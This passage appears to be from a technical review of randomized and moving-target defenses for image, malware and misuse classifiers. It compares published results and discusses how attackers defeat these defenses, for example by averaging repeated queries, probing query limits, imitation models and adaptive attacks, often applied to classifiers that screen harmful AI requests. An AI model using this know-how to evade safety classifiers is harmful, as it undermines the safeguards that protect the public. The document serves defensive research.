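The models in the pools were probably too similar, since all of them came from the same base model and the same original training images. On CIFAR-10, an SPSA image that fooled one model also fooled another in the same pool 84% of the time if both had been retrained on the same images. Retraining each model on differently transformed images lowered this rate to 78%, and lowered it from 52% to 40% on MNIST.

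Hardening some of the models made the pool more varied, but this variety shrank when all of them were hardened. In pools of four, attacks transferred least when two models (on MNIST) or three (on CIFAR-10) were hardened. Adding more noise to the weights also generally reduced transfer, until retraining could no longer restore a model's accuracy. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that transfer between models remains a problem, especially on CIFAR-10. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) later found high rates of evasion against several moving-target defenses.

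One response is to train models so that attacks don't transfer between them. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, did this on CIFAR-10 and reported much less transfer than with an existing method for making models diverse, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They propose deploying the models individually and at random, so that an attacker who steals one learns little about the others. But an attacker who can keep querying the same model still faces a fixed boundary.

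### Disagreement as an alarm

Morphence uses its pool to choose an answer. An earlier system, fMTD, also uses its pool to detect attacks. Song, Yan and Tan designed it for devices such as driver-assistance cameras (*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, 2019). A manufacturer normally installs the same model in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, extract the model and design stickers that make it misclassify road signs. The stickers should then work on every other car with that model.

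With fMTD, each car makes its own models after it leaves the factory, by copying the factory model several times while its computer is idle, randomly changing the copies' weights and retraining them. Retraining a changed copy can be up to four times faster than training from scratch. An attacker who has only the factory model doesn't know the new ones, but attacks built against the factory model still fooled any single new model 7% to 17% of the time.

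Song and colleagues noticed that when an attack did fool a new model, the label was hard to predict, even if the attacker had aimed for a particular one. Several fooled models will therefore tend to give different wrong answers. The system takes the majority answer and raises an alarm if the models disagree by more than a set amount. This resembles the grid's residual, which rises when redundant readings are inconsistent, except that no physical law makes the models agree about an unaltered image.

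If each of three models had a 17% chance of being wrong about an attacked image, and their mistakes were independent, at least two would be wrong only 7.7% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because the models all derive from the same one. They may also disagree about ordinary images that are hard to classify, causing false alarms. The factory model for CIFAR-10 mislabeled about a fifth of the validation images, compared with about 3% for German traffic signs, so false alarms would probably be more common on CIFAR-10. In one mode, the system asks a person to classify any image that sets off the alarm, so every false alarm would interrupt someone.

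Running several models also takes longer than running one. Song and colleagues reduced the delay by running them one at a time and stopping once the answers were clear enough, which made classification up to five times faster than running them all. They reported similar accuracy and detection either way.

They argue that this is stronger than earlier designs that pick one of three to six known models at random. An attacker might find a single alteration that fools all of those models, and a system that consults only one model at a time can't detect the attack by comparing their answers. However, their design depends on the attacker not having access to the new models, which is easier to ensure for a camera inside someone else's car than for an online service that answers anyone's queries.

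Disagreement between models would also be a less useful sign of an attack on misuse classifiers. Fooled traffic-sign models can give different wrong answers because there are 43 kinds of sign to choose from. A misuse classifier has only two possible answers, so all the fooled classifiers would give the same wrong one, and they would disagree with the others only if the attack failed on some of the classifiers. A company would also have to decide what to do with harmless requests on which its classifiers disagreed.

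### Adding noise to each answer

A defender can also keep one model and make its answers slightly random, for example by adding noise to each image before classifying it. This takes much less compute than training a pool of models. It slows down attackers who search for a successful alteration by comparing the model's answers on similar images.

Two similar images usually get similar scores, so the attacker has to detect a small difference. Suppose the true scores differ by 0.01 and each answer contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who compares one answer for each image will identify the higher-scoring image only about 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. A search consists of many such comparisons, and each mistake can send it in the wrong direction.

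But random noise averages out. If the attacker submits each image k times and averages the answers, the noise in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

σ√(2/k),

where σ is the noise in a single answer. With 100 submissions of each image, the attacker identifies the higher score about 92% of the time. The comparison now takes 200 queries, where it took two before. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of queries needed for the same reliability. Noise therefore makes an attack more expensive without putting it out of reach, and its value depends on how many queries the attacker can afford.

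The same applies if the attacker sees only labels. Near the decision boundary, noise makes the label vary between attempts, and the proportion of each label shows which side of the boundary the image is probably on.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) criticize random defenses for this reason. They tested several against attackers who could see scores and make up to 1,000 queries per image. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced one attack's success rate from 83% to 12%, but another's only from 99% to 81%. A third attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, succeeded slightly more often with the noise.

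This protection lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 1 percentage point. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell by 0.2 points with noise in the images and by 1.7 or 1.8 points, depending on the model, with noise in the model's output. These are averages at low noise levels, and stronger noise can reduce accuracy much more.

### Noise only where the classifier is unsure

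Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, tried to limit how much added noise affects ordinary users by adding it only when the classifier's confidence falls below a chosen level. They studied attackers who see only the label, as users of a misuse classifier normally do. These attackers have to explore the area around the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. Most ordinary images get a confident answer, so the noise doesn't affect them.

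The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for one strength of noise. The attack was PopSkipJump, which is adapted to random answers and which Zimmer and colleagues considered the strongest of its kind. The attacker could make 20,000 queries per image.

| When the defender adds noise | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| Confidence below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
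| Confidence below 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| Confidence below 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| Always | 82% | 71% |

Adding noise to every image gave the most protection at this strength but lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 points. Adding it only when the classifier's confidence was below 0.8 lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 point and kept much of the protection. The contrast was greater with stronger noise, which raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 30 when applied to every image.

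Zimmer and colleagues tried many settings, some combining noise with the confidence rule and others using random cropping. They report that robust accuracy rose by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on CIFAR-100, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2 points. In their detailed results for CIFAR-100, the gains are up to 8 points over the same defenses applied to every image, so the 20-point figure may be relative to an undefended classifier. On ImageNet the gain was at most 1 point, but the attack had little success there even without a defense.

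The confidence rule can also control a defense that isn't random. Zimmer and colleagues combined it with JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from an image, and tested it against SurFree, another label-only attack. Robust accuracy rose by up to 34 points on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the researchers attacked only 100 images at each setting, which gives a robust accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 5 points. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to exaggerate the improvement. In one series of JPEG tests on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy varied between 47% and 94% with no clear pattern as the confidence level changed. Random choice of images can't explain swings that large, so the attack itself probably performed inconsistently.

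Training the model on attacked images worked much better against PopSkipJump than random cropping did. At about 91% ordinary accuracy, the model trained this way had a robust accuracy of 83%, compared with 43% for random cropping under the confidence rule and 37% for cropping every image. Against SurFree, the confidence rule did better, with a robust accuracy of 84% compared with 76% for the model trained on attacked images. A defender can also add the confidence rule to an existing classifier without retraining it.

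A small average drop in accuracy can hide a large drop for some users. Suppose the defender adds noise to 5% of ordinary images and overall accuracy falls by 1 point. Accuracy on those images has then fallen by 20 points, since the rest are unaffected. In a misuse classifier, the requests near the boundary would include the security questions that Kramár and colleagues found hard to distinguish from harmful ones. Although users with obviously harmless requests would notice no change under the confidence rule, people who ask those security questions would get inconsistent answers.

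### Misleading scores

Some defenses change only the scores that accompany the label, not the label itself, so they don't reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The best known is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022. It adjusts the scores so that an image closer to fooling the classifier can appear farther from it. An attacker who relies on the scores then searches in the wrong direction.

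Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, showed that this protection depends heavily on the attacker trusting the classifier's scores. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier labeled correctly, using one standard attack and three versions of it that account for misleading scores in different ways. The table gives the results for one of their three classifiers.

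| Defense | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under the standard attack | Lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Noise added to images | 95.7% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, sine version | 100% | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The linear version of AAA did best of the four defenses under the standard attack but worst once the attacker adapted. Its designers knew about this weakness and had introduced the sine version to fix it, but that version also lost 20 points. Adding noise to images did worse than both versions under the standard attack but better than both once the attacker adapted. However, none of these attacks averaged repeated answers, so they did not test the known weakness of noise.

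Fu and colleagues' own method, the Dashed Line Defense, addresses the regularity that makes AAA predictable. Within each small range, the reported score switches back and forth between rising and falling as the image gets closer to fooling the classifier. The attacker can't tell which of the two applies to a particular image, so reversing direction doesn't help for long.

The Dashed Line Defense's lowest accuracy, 66.3%, came against an attack that sometimes accepts an apparently worse image to avoid getting stuck. That attack is inefficient in general, since it left even the undefended classifier with 61.5% accuracy. The defense therefore added less than 5 points of accuracy against this attack, and a more efficient adaptive attack might lower the defended classifier's accuracy further.

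Javeri and colleagues found a similar weakness in AAA. On a different ImageNet classifier, a standard attack fooled the sine version on 27% of images, and an adaptive one on 41%. They also tested a defense that multiplies the model's raw scores by a random amount. An attacker who averaged ten answers succeeded on 36% of images. Their own defense is deterministic. It calculates which direction the attacker would need to follow and adjusts the scores to point elsewhere. The two adaptive attacks succeeded against it on 24% and 30% of images, but a standard attack succeeded on 34% with the same classifier, so the adaptive results don't represent its worst case.

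These defenses still distort the scores a classifier returns. Javeri and colleagues added up the changes to all the probabilities returned for an image, a total that can't exceed 2. The average was 0.58 for their defense, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for noise added to images. Users who need only the label lose nothing, but those who rely on the confidence score, for example to decide which images a person should check, get a less accurate number.

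Changing the scores doesn't help if the attacker never sees them. Fu and colleagues point out that the Dashed Line Defense doesn't move the decision boundary, so it neither helps nor hinders an attacker who uses only labels. The defense would therefore not protect a misuse classifier that shows users only whether it blocked a request.

### Attackers and defenses that learn

The AAA results depended on researchers thinking of the right adaptation. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) instead let the attacker find one by reinforcement learning. Their attackers see only labels and learn to adjust the settings of an existing attack according to how the system responds. In some tests, the attackers also learn to disguise their queries.

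The defense in these tests compares each query with earlier queries it flagged as part of an attack. If the new query is similar enough, the system returns the second most likely label. The researchers chose this over refusing because an attacker would learn from a refusal that the attack had been detected. They set the similarity threshold by hand in the fixed version, while a second program adjusts it during use in the learning version.

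The experiments tested two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on CIFAR-10. Each attack could make up to 5,000 queries and succeeded if it produced the chosen wrong label with a sufficiently small change to the image. The percentages come from 100 attempts.

| Attacker | Defense | BAGS success | HSJA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learns | None | 100% | 100% |
| Default settings | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
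| Learns | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Default settings | Learns | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Trained, then held fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then held fixed | Learns again | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Learns at the same time | 0% to 5% | 1% to 23% |

In the first row, a classifier with no defense resisted 95% of attacks by BAGS with its default settings, so a test using only that attack would have made the classifier seem robust. The fixed defense looked almost perfect until the attacker learned to get around it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found the same with Blacklight, an existing defense that also looks for similar queries. HSJA succeeded against it 15% of the time with default settings and 78% after learning.

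In the sixth and seventh rows, the side that kept learning had the advantage over the side that had stopped. When both learned at once, the outcome varied between training runs, and the ranges give the best case for each side. The defense did worse on MNIST, where an attacker who learned against the trained defense succeeded 39% of the time with BAGS and 36% with HSJA.

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images stayed between 91.4% and 91.7% in all of these tests, compared with 91.7% for the undefended model, so ordinary users lost very little accuracy. However, harmless requests to a misuse classifier can resemble an attacker's more closely than these test images did, and a defense that looks for similar queries might treat a security researcher's series of related questions as part of an attack.

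A misuse classifier also has fewer ways to mislead an attacker. An image classifier can return a plausible wrong label without helping the attacker, but a misuse classifier's only wrong answer to a harmful request is to allow it. It could still confuse an attacker by blocking harmless test queries that resemble the attack, but it would then also block similar harmless requests from other users.

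## Malware detectors: an independent test of moving-target defenses

Most of the image defenses faced only attacks that their own designers had chosen, so their results are hard to compare. Rashid and Such were the first to test several moving-target defenses against the same attackers, using malware detectors, in a comparison published in 2023 and revised in 2025. The comparison isn't wholly independent, because they had designed StratDef, one of the four moving defenses.

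A malware detector resembles a misuse classifier more closely than an image classifier does. It sorts files into only two classes, malware and harmless. The attacker can't change a file freely, because the altered program still has to do its damage, much as someone rewording a request still has to ask for the same dangerous help. False positives affect people with harmless software.

### The defenses and the attackers

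Rashid and Such divide moving-target defenses into two types. A dynamic defense may give the same file different answers at different times, usually because it picks a model for each file, as a randomized classifier does. A hybrid defense, which is a form of rotation, gives the same answer until some condition is met, such as a set number of queries, and then replaces its models.

| Defense | Type | Setup in the tests |
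|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Hybrid | 20 altered copies of one network vote; new copies replace them when the system is idle |
| Morphence | Hybrid | Four altered copies of one model, three of them hardened; a new pool takes over after 1,000 queries |
| MTDeep | Dynamic | Picks one of five neural networks for each file |
| StratDef | Dynamic | Picks one of several different kinds of model for each file |
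| Majority voting | Fixed | StratDef's models vote |
| Veto voting | Fixed | Flags a file if any of StratDef's models flags it |
| Hardened network | Fixed | One neural network, trained partly on evasive samples |

DeepMTD is a later version of fMTD, the system that Song and colleagues designed for cameras in cars.

The researchers used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. From each collection, they took between 5,560 and 19,696 malicious files and an equal number of harmless ones. The detectors' input was a list of each file's features, such as the permissions an app requests. The format of the Windows data allowed attackers fewer kinds of change than the Android data did.

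One attacker could see only the detector's verdicts. The other also had the defender's training data, as might happen after a leak. Neither knew that the detector was a moving target, although Rashid and Such designed their main attack to work even if it was. Both attackers tried imitation attacks and query attacks. In an imitation attack, the attacker trains models to stand in for the detector, develops samples that evade them, and relies on those samples to evade the detector too. In a query attack, the attacker adjusts each sample in response to the detector's verdicts.

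The researchers altered lists of features, not working programs. They ruled out changes known to break a program but didn't test the rest in running programs, so evading a detector with real malware could be harder than it was in their tests.

### How much malware got through

| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, verdicts only: average | 56% | 50.3% | 12.9% |
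| Imitation, verdicts only: highest | 96.3% | 96.1% | 42.3% |
| Queries, verdicts only: average | 72% | 90.3% | 69% |
| Queries, verdicts only: highest | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Queries, with training data: average | 84.6% | 79.6% | 91% |
| Queries, with training data: highest | 99% | 100% | 94% |

The evasion rates for imitation attacks measure how often samples that had already fooled the attacker's own models also fooled the target detector. They are not shares of all the malware the attacker started with.

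Moving defenses often did no better than fixed ones. In imitation attacks on AndroZoo, more than 80% of the samples evaded nearly all the moving defenses once the attacker had verdicts on more than 100 files. StratDef and the three fixed defenses did much better. DeepMTD and MTDeep performed poorly in every kind of test. They gave minimal protection against query attacks, as did majority voting and the hardened network.

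Morphence and StratDef did better, but not consistently. Imitation attacks evaded Morphence only about 1% of the time on the Windows files and StratDef less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, but query attacks got past both defenses on the same data. StratDef's best result against query attacks was on DREBIN, where an attacker who saw only verdicts succeeded about 20% of the time. Veto voting, which never changes, did about as well there with the same models.

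Having the training data helped attackers less than one might expect. In query attacks it raised the average evasion rate on DREBIN and the Windows files, but the average on AndroZoo was lower, possibly because the averages for attackers with the data include runs with very small query limits. In imitation attacks, models trained on the detector's verdicts sometimes worked better than models trained on the defender's own data, probably because the verdicts reflect how that detector behaves. Keeping the training data secret would therefore give a defender only limited protection.

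### Trying the same sample again

A moving defense should at least make a successful attack unreliable. To test this, the researchers submitted each evasive sample 100 times and counted how often it evaded detection. Against every defense except StratDef, samples that succeeded once did so every time. This is partly due to the test's design in Morphence's case, since 100 submissions are far fewer than the 1,000 queries that trigger a new pool.

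Samples from the imitation attack evaded StratDef in 95% of attempts with DREBIN, 65.4% with AndroZoo and 53% with the Windows files. A sample with a 53% chance each time has a 90% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. Blocking about half of attempts would prevent about half of the infections when someone spreads malware to thousands of computers, but it would barely hinder someone who can keep resubmitting a request to a misuse classifier.

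Rashid and Such also measured how much StratDef's answers varied when they resubmitted ordinary files, both harmless and malicious. The comparison is rough, because they don't explain exactly how they calculated the variation.

| Data | Variation on ordinary files | Failed attempts with evasive samples |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 5.7% | 5% |
| SLEIPNIR | 2.7% | 47% |

On DREBIN, choosing among models disrupted attacks about as often as it changed the answers for ordinary files. On the Windows files, it disrupted attacks far more often than it changed the answers for ordinary files. A defender would want that difference from a randomized classifier, but the DREBIN result shows that a pool of different kinds of model doesn't guarantee it.

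### Why moving helped so little

Two of the four defenses changed little during the tests. MTDeep calculates the best mix of its five networks, and in these tests the best mix was always a single network. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and its answers rarely changed. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026), in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, say it is unclear how often, if ever, DeepMTD's models were replaced during the tests, so its poor results may be due more to the test setup than to its design.

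Morphence did change its pool of models, but only after 1,000 queries, which was too late to stop a query attack. Attacks on most defenses succeeded after an average of fewer than 100 queries on the Android data and fewer than 150 on the Windows data, so an attacker could finish several before the pool changed.

The more basic problem is that models trained on the same data share weaknesses, so replacing one model with another doesn't remove them. On the Android data, an imitation attack based on the detector's verdicts on only two files, one harmless and one malicious, succeeded about 40% of the time. With more files the rate rose above 90%, and about 100 were enough for a useful imitation. Two verdicts reveal almost nothing about where a particular detector's boundary lies, so much of the attackers' success probably came from weaknesses that most detectors trained on such data would have.

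Attackers also did better when they checked that a sample fooled several kinds of imitation model before using it. This raised the evasion rate on the Android data from about 50% to more than 65% against most defenses.

Adding more models wasn't enough to make a defense robust, since DeepMTD had 20 and was less robust than Morphence with four. Rashid and Such attribute Morphence and StratDef's better results partly to a more varied set of models. That explanation fits StratDef better than Morphence, because StratDef combines decision trees, neural networks and other kinds of model, while Morphence's models are all altered copies of one. Rashid and Such didn't report how often attacks transferred between the models within each pool, so their evidence for shared weaknesses is strong but indirect.

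### What an outsider can learn about the defense

Rashid and Such also tested whether an attacker could work out how a defense operates from its verdicts alone. Submitting the same files repeatedly showed which defenses were dynamic. StratDef's verdicts varied, while those of DeepMTD, MTDeep and the voting systems almost never did. An attacker who sees no variation knows that a successful sample will keep working.

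The researchers then estimated Morphence's query limit by submitting one file up to 10,000 times. The verdict was different between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and again between 7,000 and 8,000. They correctly inferred that the pool changed after 1,000 queries or fewer. An attacker who knows the limit can complete an attack before the pool changes.

The same experiment suggests that each replacement changed little. If a new pool took over every 1,000 queries, the file passed through ten pools, and seven of them gave the same verdict. This result comes from only one file, and the researchers note that some files might show no change at all.

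The experiment ran with no other users on the system. On a busy service, other people's queries would also count toward the limit, so an attacker would find the limit harder to estimate and would have less time with each pool.

### How StratDef chooses its models

Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, argue that earlier moving-target defenses paid too little attention to which models to include and how often to use each. StratDef starts with a large set of candidates: decision trees, random forests (which combine many decision trees), neural networks and support vector machines, with and without hardening. It tests each candidate on mixtures of ordinary files and attacks, and gives it the score

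S = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate.

The false negative rate is the share of malware that the model misses. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged files that are malware. AUC measures how well the model ranks malware above harmless files across all thresholds. The highest possible score is 3.

The last two terms weight false positives and missed malware equally, although harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones in ordinary use. A defender can change the formula to penalize false positives more.

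StratDef then selects either the five highest-scoring models or the best model of each kind. It repeats this for different proportions of attacks and pools the results. The researchers compared three ways of choosing among the selected models:

- The uniform method uses every model equally often.
- The ranked method uses better models more often, in proportion to their rank. With four models, the best one handles 40% of files and the others 30%, 20% and 10%.
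- The game-theoretic method calculates the best mix against an attacker who responds to it, balancing accuracy on ordinary files against resistance to attacks.

Selecting the best model of each kind and mixing them by the game-theoretic method worked best, and the later comparison used this version. The uniform method is the least predictable, but it did worst because it sends too many files to weak models.

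### How much of StratDef's gain comes from moving

The table shows accuracy on DREBIN when every file was an attack by the strongest attacker, who had the training data.

| Detector | Evasive samples caught |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine, no defense | 2% |
| Neural network, no defense | 7% |
| Majority voting with StratDef's models | at most 30% |
| Best single hardened models | over 50% |
| StratDef, best version | 52.6% |

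On the Windows files, the best version of StratDef caught every attack, and the best hardened models caught more than 90%. The paper's headline gain of more than 50 percentage points is therefore over undefended models. On DREBIN, StratDef had only a small advantage over the best single hardened model. Rashid and Such acknowledge that StratDef and that model sometimes perform similarly, and say that StratDef makes it easier to select a good model and harder for an attacker to imitate the detector.

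The published examples of StratDef's mixes help to explain why. In the version that selects the five highest-scoring models, the game-theoretic method gave the following mix for DREBIN and the strongest attacker:

| Share of files that are attacks | Models in use |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | One hardened random forest |
| 30% to 40% | Two models, used 51% and 49% of the time |
| 50% or more | One hardened decision tree 98.6% of the time, another decision tree 1.4% |

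Ryan and colleagues criticize StratDef for relying on one model more than 98% of the time in a likely deployment setting. The later comparison used a version with a more varied selection, but against a weak attacker on DREBIN, that version also used only one model, a random forest, whenever attacks made up half of the files or fewer.

Harmful requests are normally a tiny share of those a misuse classifier receives, so with a similar set of candidates, StratDef's calculation would probably lead to using the single most accurate classifier all the time. StratDef avoids this by default, assuming the strongest attacker and the highest rate of attack when the defender has no better information. A defender who uses this default gets models chosen for hostile conditions, even when nearly every user is harmless.

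### Accuracy and false positives on harmless software

All four moving defenses were more than 90% accurate on ordinary files. But half of the test files were harmless, so a detector that was 90% accurate could have flagged as many as 20% of the harmless files if all its errors were false positives.

Rashid and Such describe StratDef's false positive rate as "quite low" when it uses the ranked or game-theoretic method, and the later comparison found StratDef better balanced than its rivals. Morphence and veto voting, two of the more robust defenses, had higher false positive rates. Veto voting got much of its robustness by blocking more software overall, benign as well as malicious. Its false positive rate reached 25% on DREBIN in the StratDef study, because the system repeats every false positive that any of its models makes.

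Hardening a model can also increase its false positives. On DREBIN, this happened with the heavily hardened neural networks and support vector machines, while hardened random forests were less affected. StratDef's burden on users therefore depends on which models it selects.

StratDef took about as long to run as a single model because only one model examines each file, whereas voting requires every model to finish.

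### Design recommendations and later tests

In the 2023 version, Rashid and Such advised against moving-target defenses that behave statically. In the 2025 version, they recommend that designers check in operation that the defense really moves, since MTDeep and DeepMTD were both designed to move. Ryan and colleagues argue that choosing among a fixed set of models isn't enough, because a capable attacker can eventually learn them all. They want defenses to keep making new models, but among 122 papers of interest they found only four with defenses that did.

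One of these, Sardino, is a 2023 successor to DeepMTD that the comparison left out. It makes a new set of models for every camera frame. DeepMTD needs about 45 minutes to make 20 models, while Sardino makes a set in milliseconds. Sardino doesn't check the new models' accuracy, because checking 100 models would take 7.2 seconds. A company that replaced its misuse classifier this quickly would also have no time to measure each new one's false positive rate.

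Rashid and Such recommend combining different kinds of model to reduce shared weaknesses. *MTDroid* (2024) follows this approach for Android malware and also trains its models on different parts of the data. It reports better robustness than earlier methods across three datasets. According to Ryan and colleagues, robustness rose as the designers added more variants of each model, but accuracy on ordinary files fell. They also question whether the system could update itself in practice, since updates depend on identifying the malware it has missed and on correct labels for new files.

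*MorphStrata* (2026) provides some support from time-series forecasting. Its pools of models gave better protection when the models' weights differed more, although models with different weights can still share weaknesses.

Another recommendation is to avoid timing changes only by users' queries, as Morphence does, because an attacker can then influence the timing. Ryan and colleagues add that an attacker could flood such a system with queries, leaving it too busy to prepare new models. MTDroid still uses queries as one of its triggers. A related recommendation is to assume that attackers will discover settings such as the query limit, and to design the defense to work anyway.

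Rashid and Such also recommend combining a moving defense with monitoring, because moving the detector doesn't reveal that an attack is under way. Their separate monitoring system, *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), checks a series of queries for signs of an attack. They report that it reduced the success of query attacks by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware. This kind of monitoring can't detect an attacker who develops samples entirely on imitation models trained with leaked data, because that attacker sends the detector nothing until the sample is finished.

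## Equally accurate models and the users whose results change

Rashid and Such traced much of the weakness of moving defenses to models that make the same mistakes. A defender therefore needs alternatives that make different mistakes but are about as accurate as the deployed model. Such models exist in large numbers for many tasks. Swapping one for another barely changes average accuracy but changes the results for particular people.

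### The set of near-optimal models

Near-optimal models are different models for the same task whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Together they form the Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error rate of model f and f* is the best model available, the set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

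*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to 3 percentage points as the typical tolerance ε. Their version also penalizes complicated models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the margin from any reference model that performs well enough, which would suit a company already using a classifier.

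Developers produce several near-optimal models as a by-product of training with different random seeds or settings. They deploy one and discard the rest, which Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping.

### Switching after an attack

Hsu and colleagues propose that a defender who discovers an attack on the deployed model should switch to another near-optimal model that behaves differently on the affected inputs. The defender doesn't have to retrain anything or work out how the attack was made. They call this reactive robustness, and note that a defender could also rotate the models routinely.

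The possible gain depends on how often the two models disagree about the attacked inputs. Let L′(f₀) be the attacked model's error rate on those inputs, L′(f) the replacement's error rate on the same inputs, and Δ′ the share of them on which the two models disagree. The replacement can be right where the old model was wrong only if they disagree there, so

|L′(f) − L′(f₀)| ≤ Δ′.

If the old model misclassifies 80% of the attacked inputs and its replacement classifies 5% of them differently, the replacement still misclassifies at least 75%.

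A misuse classifier has only two outputs, so of the harmful requests that got past the old classifier, the new one blocks exactly those on which the two disagree. With more classes, the new classifier may disagree with the old one and still be wrong. A company that has collected such requests can run every classifier in its pool on them and deploy the one that blocks the most. But it has to notice the attack first, and by then the attacker may already have the answers to those requests. The company also can't use this test to predict how well the replacement will block attacks written specifically for it.

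Linear models, which add up weighted features, show what kind of difference is useful. Suppose the attacker pushes every input a distance η in the direction that hurts the old model most. If the two models' lists of weights, treated as directions in space, are at an angle θ, the push moves each input toward the replacement's decision boundary by only

η cos θ.

When the angle θ between the old and new boundaries is 60 degrees, the attack has half its original effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. Changing only a classifier's threshold keeps the new boundary parallel to the old one, so θ is zero and the attack keeps its full strength. The boundaries of two equally accurate models can be at a wide angle to each other only if the data contains different features that predict about equally well.

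### Experiments on trees and small networks

Hsu and colleagues ran their main tests on small decision trees, which classify a record using a few yes-or-no questions. An algorithm can list the near-optimal trees when they are this small. For six datasets on topics such as credit, diabetes and reoffending, it found on average between 100,000 and 1.5 million such trees per dataset.

The researchers attacked the best tree with full knowledge of it, then tested the altered records on the other trees. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on unaltered records generally resisted the attack better. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets and weaker on the other two. Disagreement on unaltered inputs predicted transfer better here than it did for the digit classifiers that Roy and colleagues tested, perhaps because these models were all of the same kind and faced the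 same attack.

The trees that best resisted attack differed greatly from the original, so switching to one of them would also change many results for ordinary users. On two datasets, however, some trees matched the best tree on every ordinary record tested and still did well under attack. A defender would want these trees but can find them only by testing on attacked inputs.

In a separate test on three datasets, changing a single yes-or-no feature in each record lowered the accuracy of all but one of the individual trees by at least 60 percentage points. An attacker who learns the replacement can therefore defeat it too, so switching only delays the attacker.

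An attacker who knows several trees might look for changes that fool all of them. The researchers simulated this with up to ten dissimilar trees, and the attack grew weaker against each tree as the number rose. But their search time grows exponentially with the number of trees, and they used samples of only 100 records. Rashid and Such's attackers did better when they checked each malware sample against several models, so the difficulty of fooling several models at once may be specific to small trees with few features to change.

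Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. As the attack grew stronger, the best replacement network agreed less with the original. But the margin for inclusion in the pool was loose. On two of the three datasets, a network's loss (the error measure used in training) could be up to 80% above the best network's.

The researchers also tested ten image classifiers on photographs of animals. All ten used the same large pretrained network but differed in the parts added to it. Each was about 97.3% accurate on unaltered images. A direct attack on one classifier reduced its accuracy to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images. Switching to another classifier recovered an average of 17.7 points, about a third of the accuracy lost.

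That image test is probably the best guide to misuse classifiers, because a company would likely build its classifiers on the same language model. The tree results are harder to apply. Each tree used at most five checks in a row to classify a record with 15 to 82 features, while a misuse classifier has to classify free text that an attacker can reword in many ways. Nobody can list all the near-optimal versions of a large network, so a company would choose from the few it had trained.

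Those few models may make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more often between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The inequality for attacked inputs holds for any classifier, but the large gains from switching among trees may not extend to language models.

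### What a diverse pool reveals

The differences that stop attacks from transferring also expose more of the training data. Suppose an outsider obtains m of the N models in the pool and averages their predictions for some input x. Let p be the share of training records like x that have a positive label, μ the average prediction of the whole pool, and σ² the variance of the pool's predictions. Hsu and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the outsider's average and p is at most

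√[(p − μ)² + (N − m)σ² / ((N − 1)m)].

If the average of a pool of 1,000 models is exactly right but a fifth of the models disagree with the rest, σ² is 0.16. The limit on the gap then falls from 0.40 with one model to 0.13 with ten and 0.04 with 100. If all the models were identical, using more than one would add no information.

The researchers then trained trees on 100 records and used a program to try to reconstruct those records from up to 200 of the trees. The program made fewer errors when the trees differed more. To balance leakage against robustness, the researchers suggest disclosing no more models once reconstruction errors have fallen 35% below a baseline, a figure they offer only as an illustration, or once further models add little robustness. Under that rule, a defender could disclose two trees for the reoffending data and 12 for the diabetes data.

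The reconstruction program had complete copies of the trees, whereas a user of a misuse classifier sees only whether it blocked a request. But rotation exposes each classifier to attackers in turn, so an attacker who copied each one would eventually have the whole pool. They might then learn which kinds of dangerous request the company had used as training examples and which it had overlooked.

A single training record is harder to detect because it has little effect on which models are near-optimal. If K of n records change, every model in the old set remains in the new one as long as the tolerance widens by 2K/n. Even with the tolerance unchanged, more than 80% of the trees stayed in the set after the researchers altered 6% of the data. So a company could keep using the same pool of models for some time while adding a few new examples to its training data.

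### Lost average accuracy

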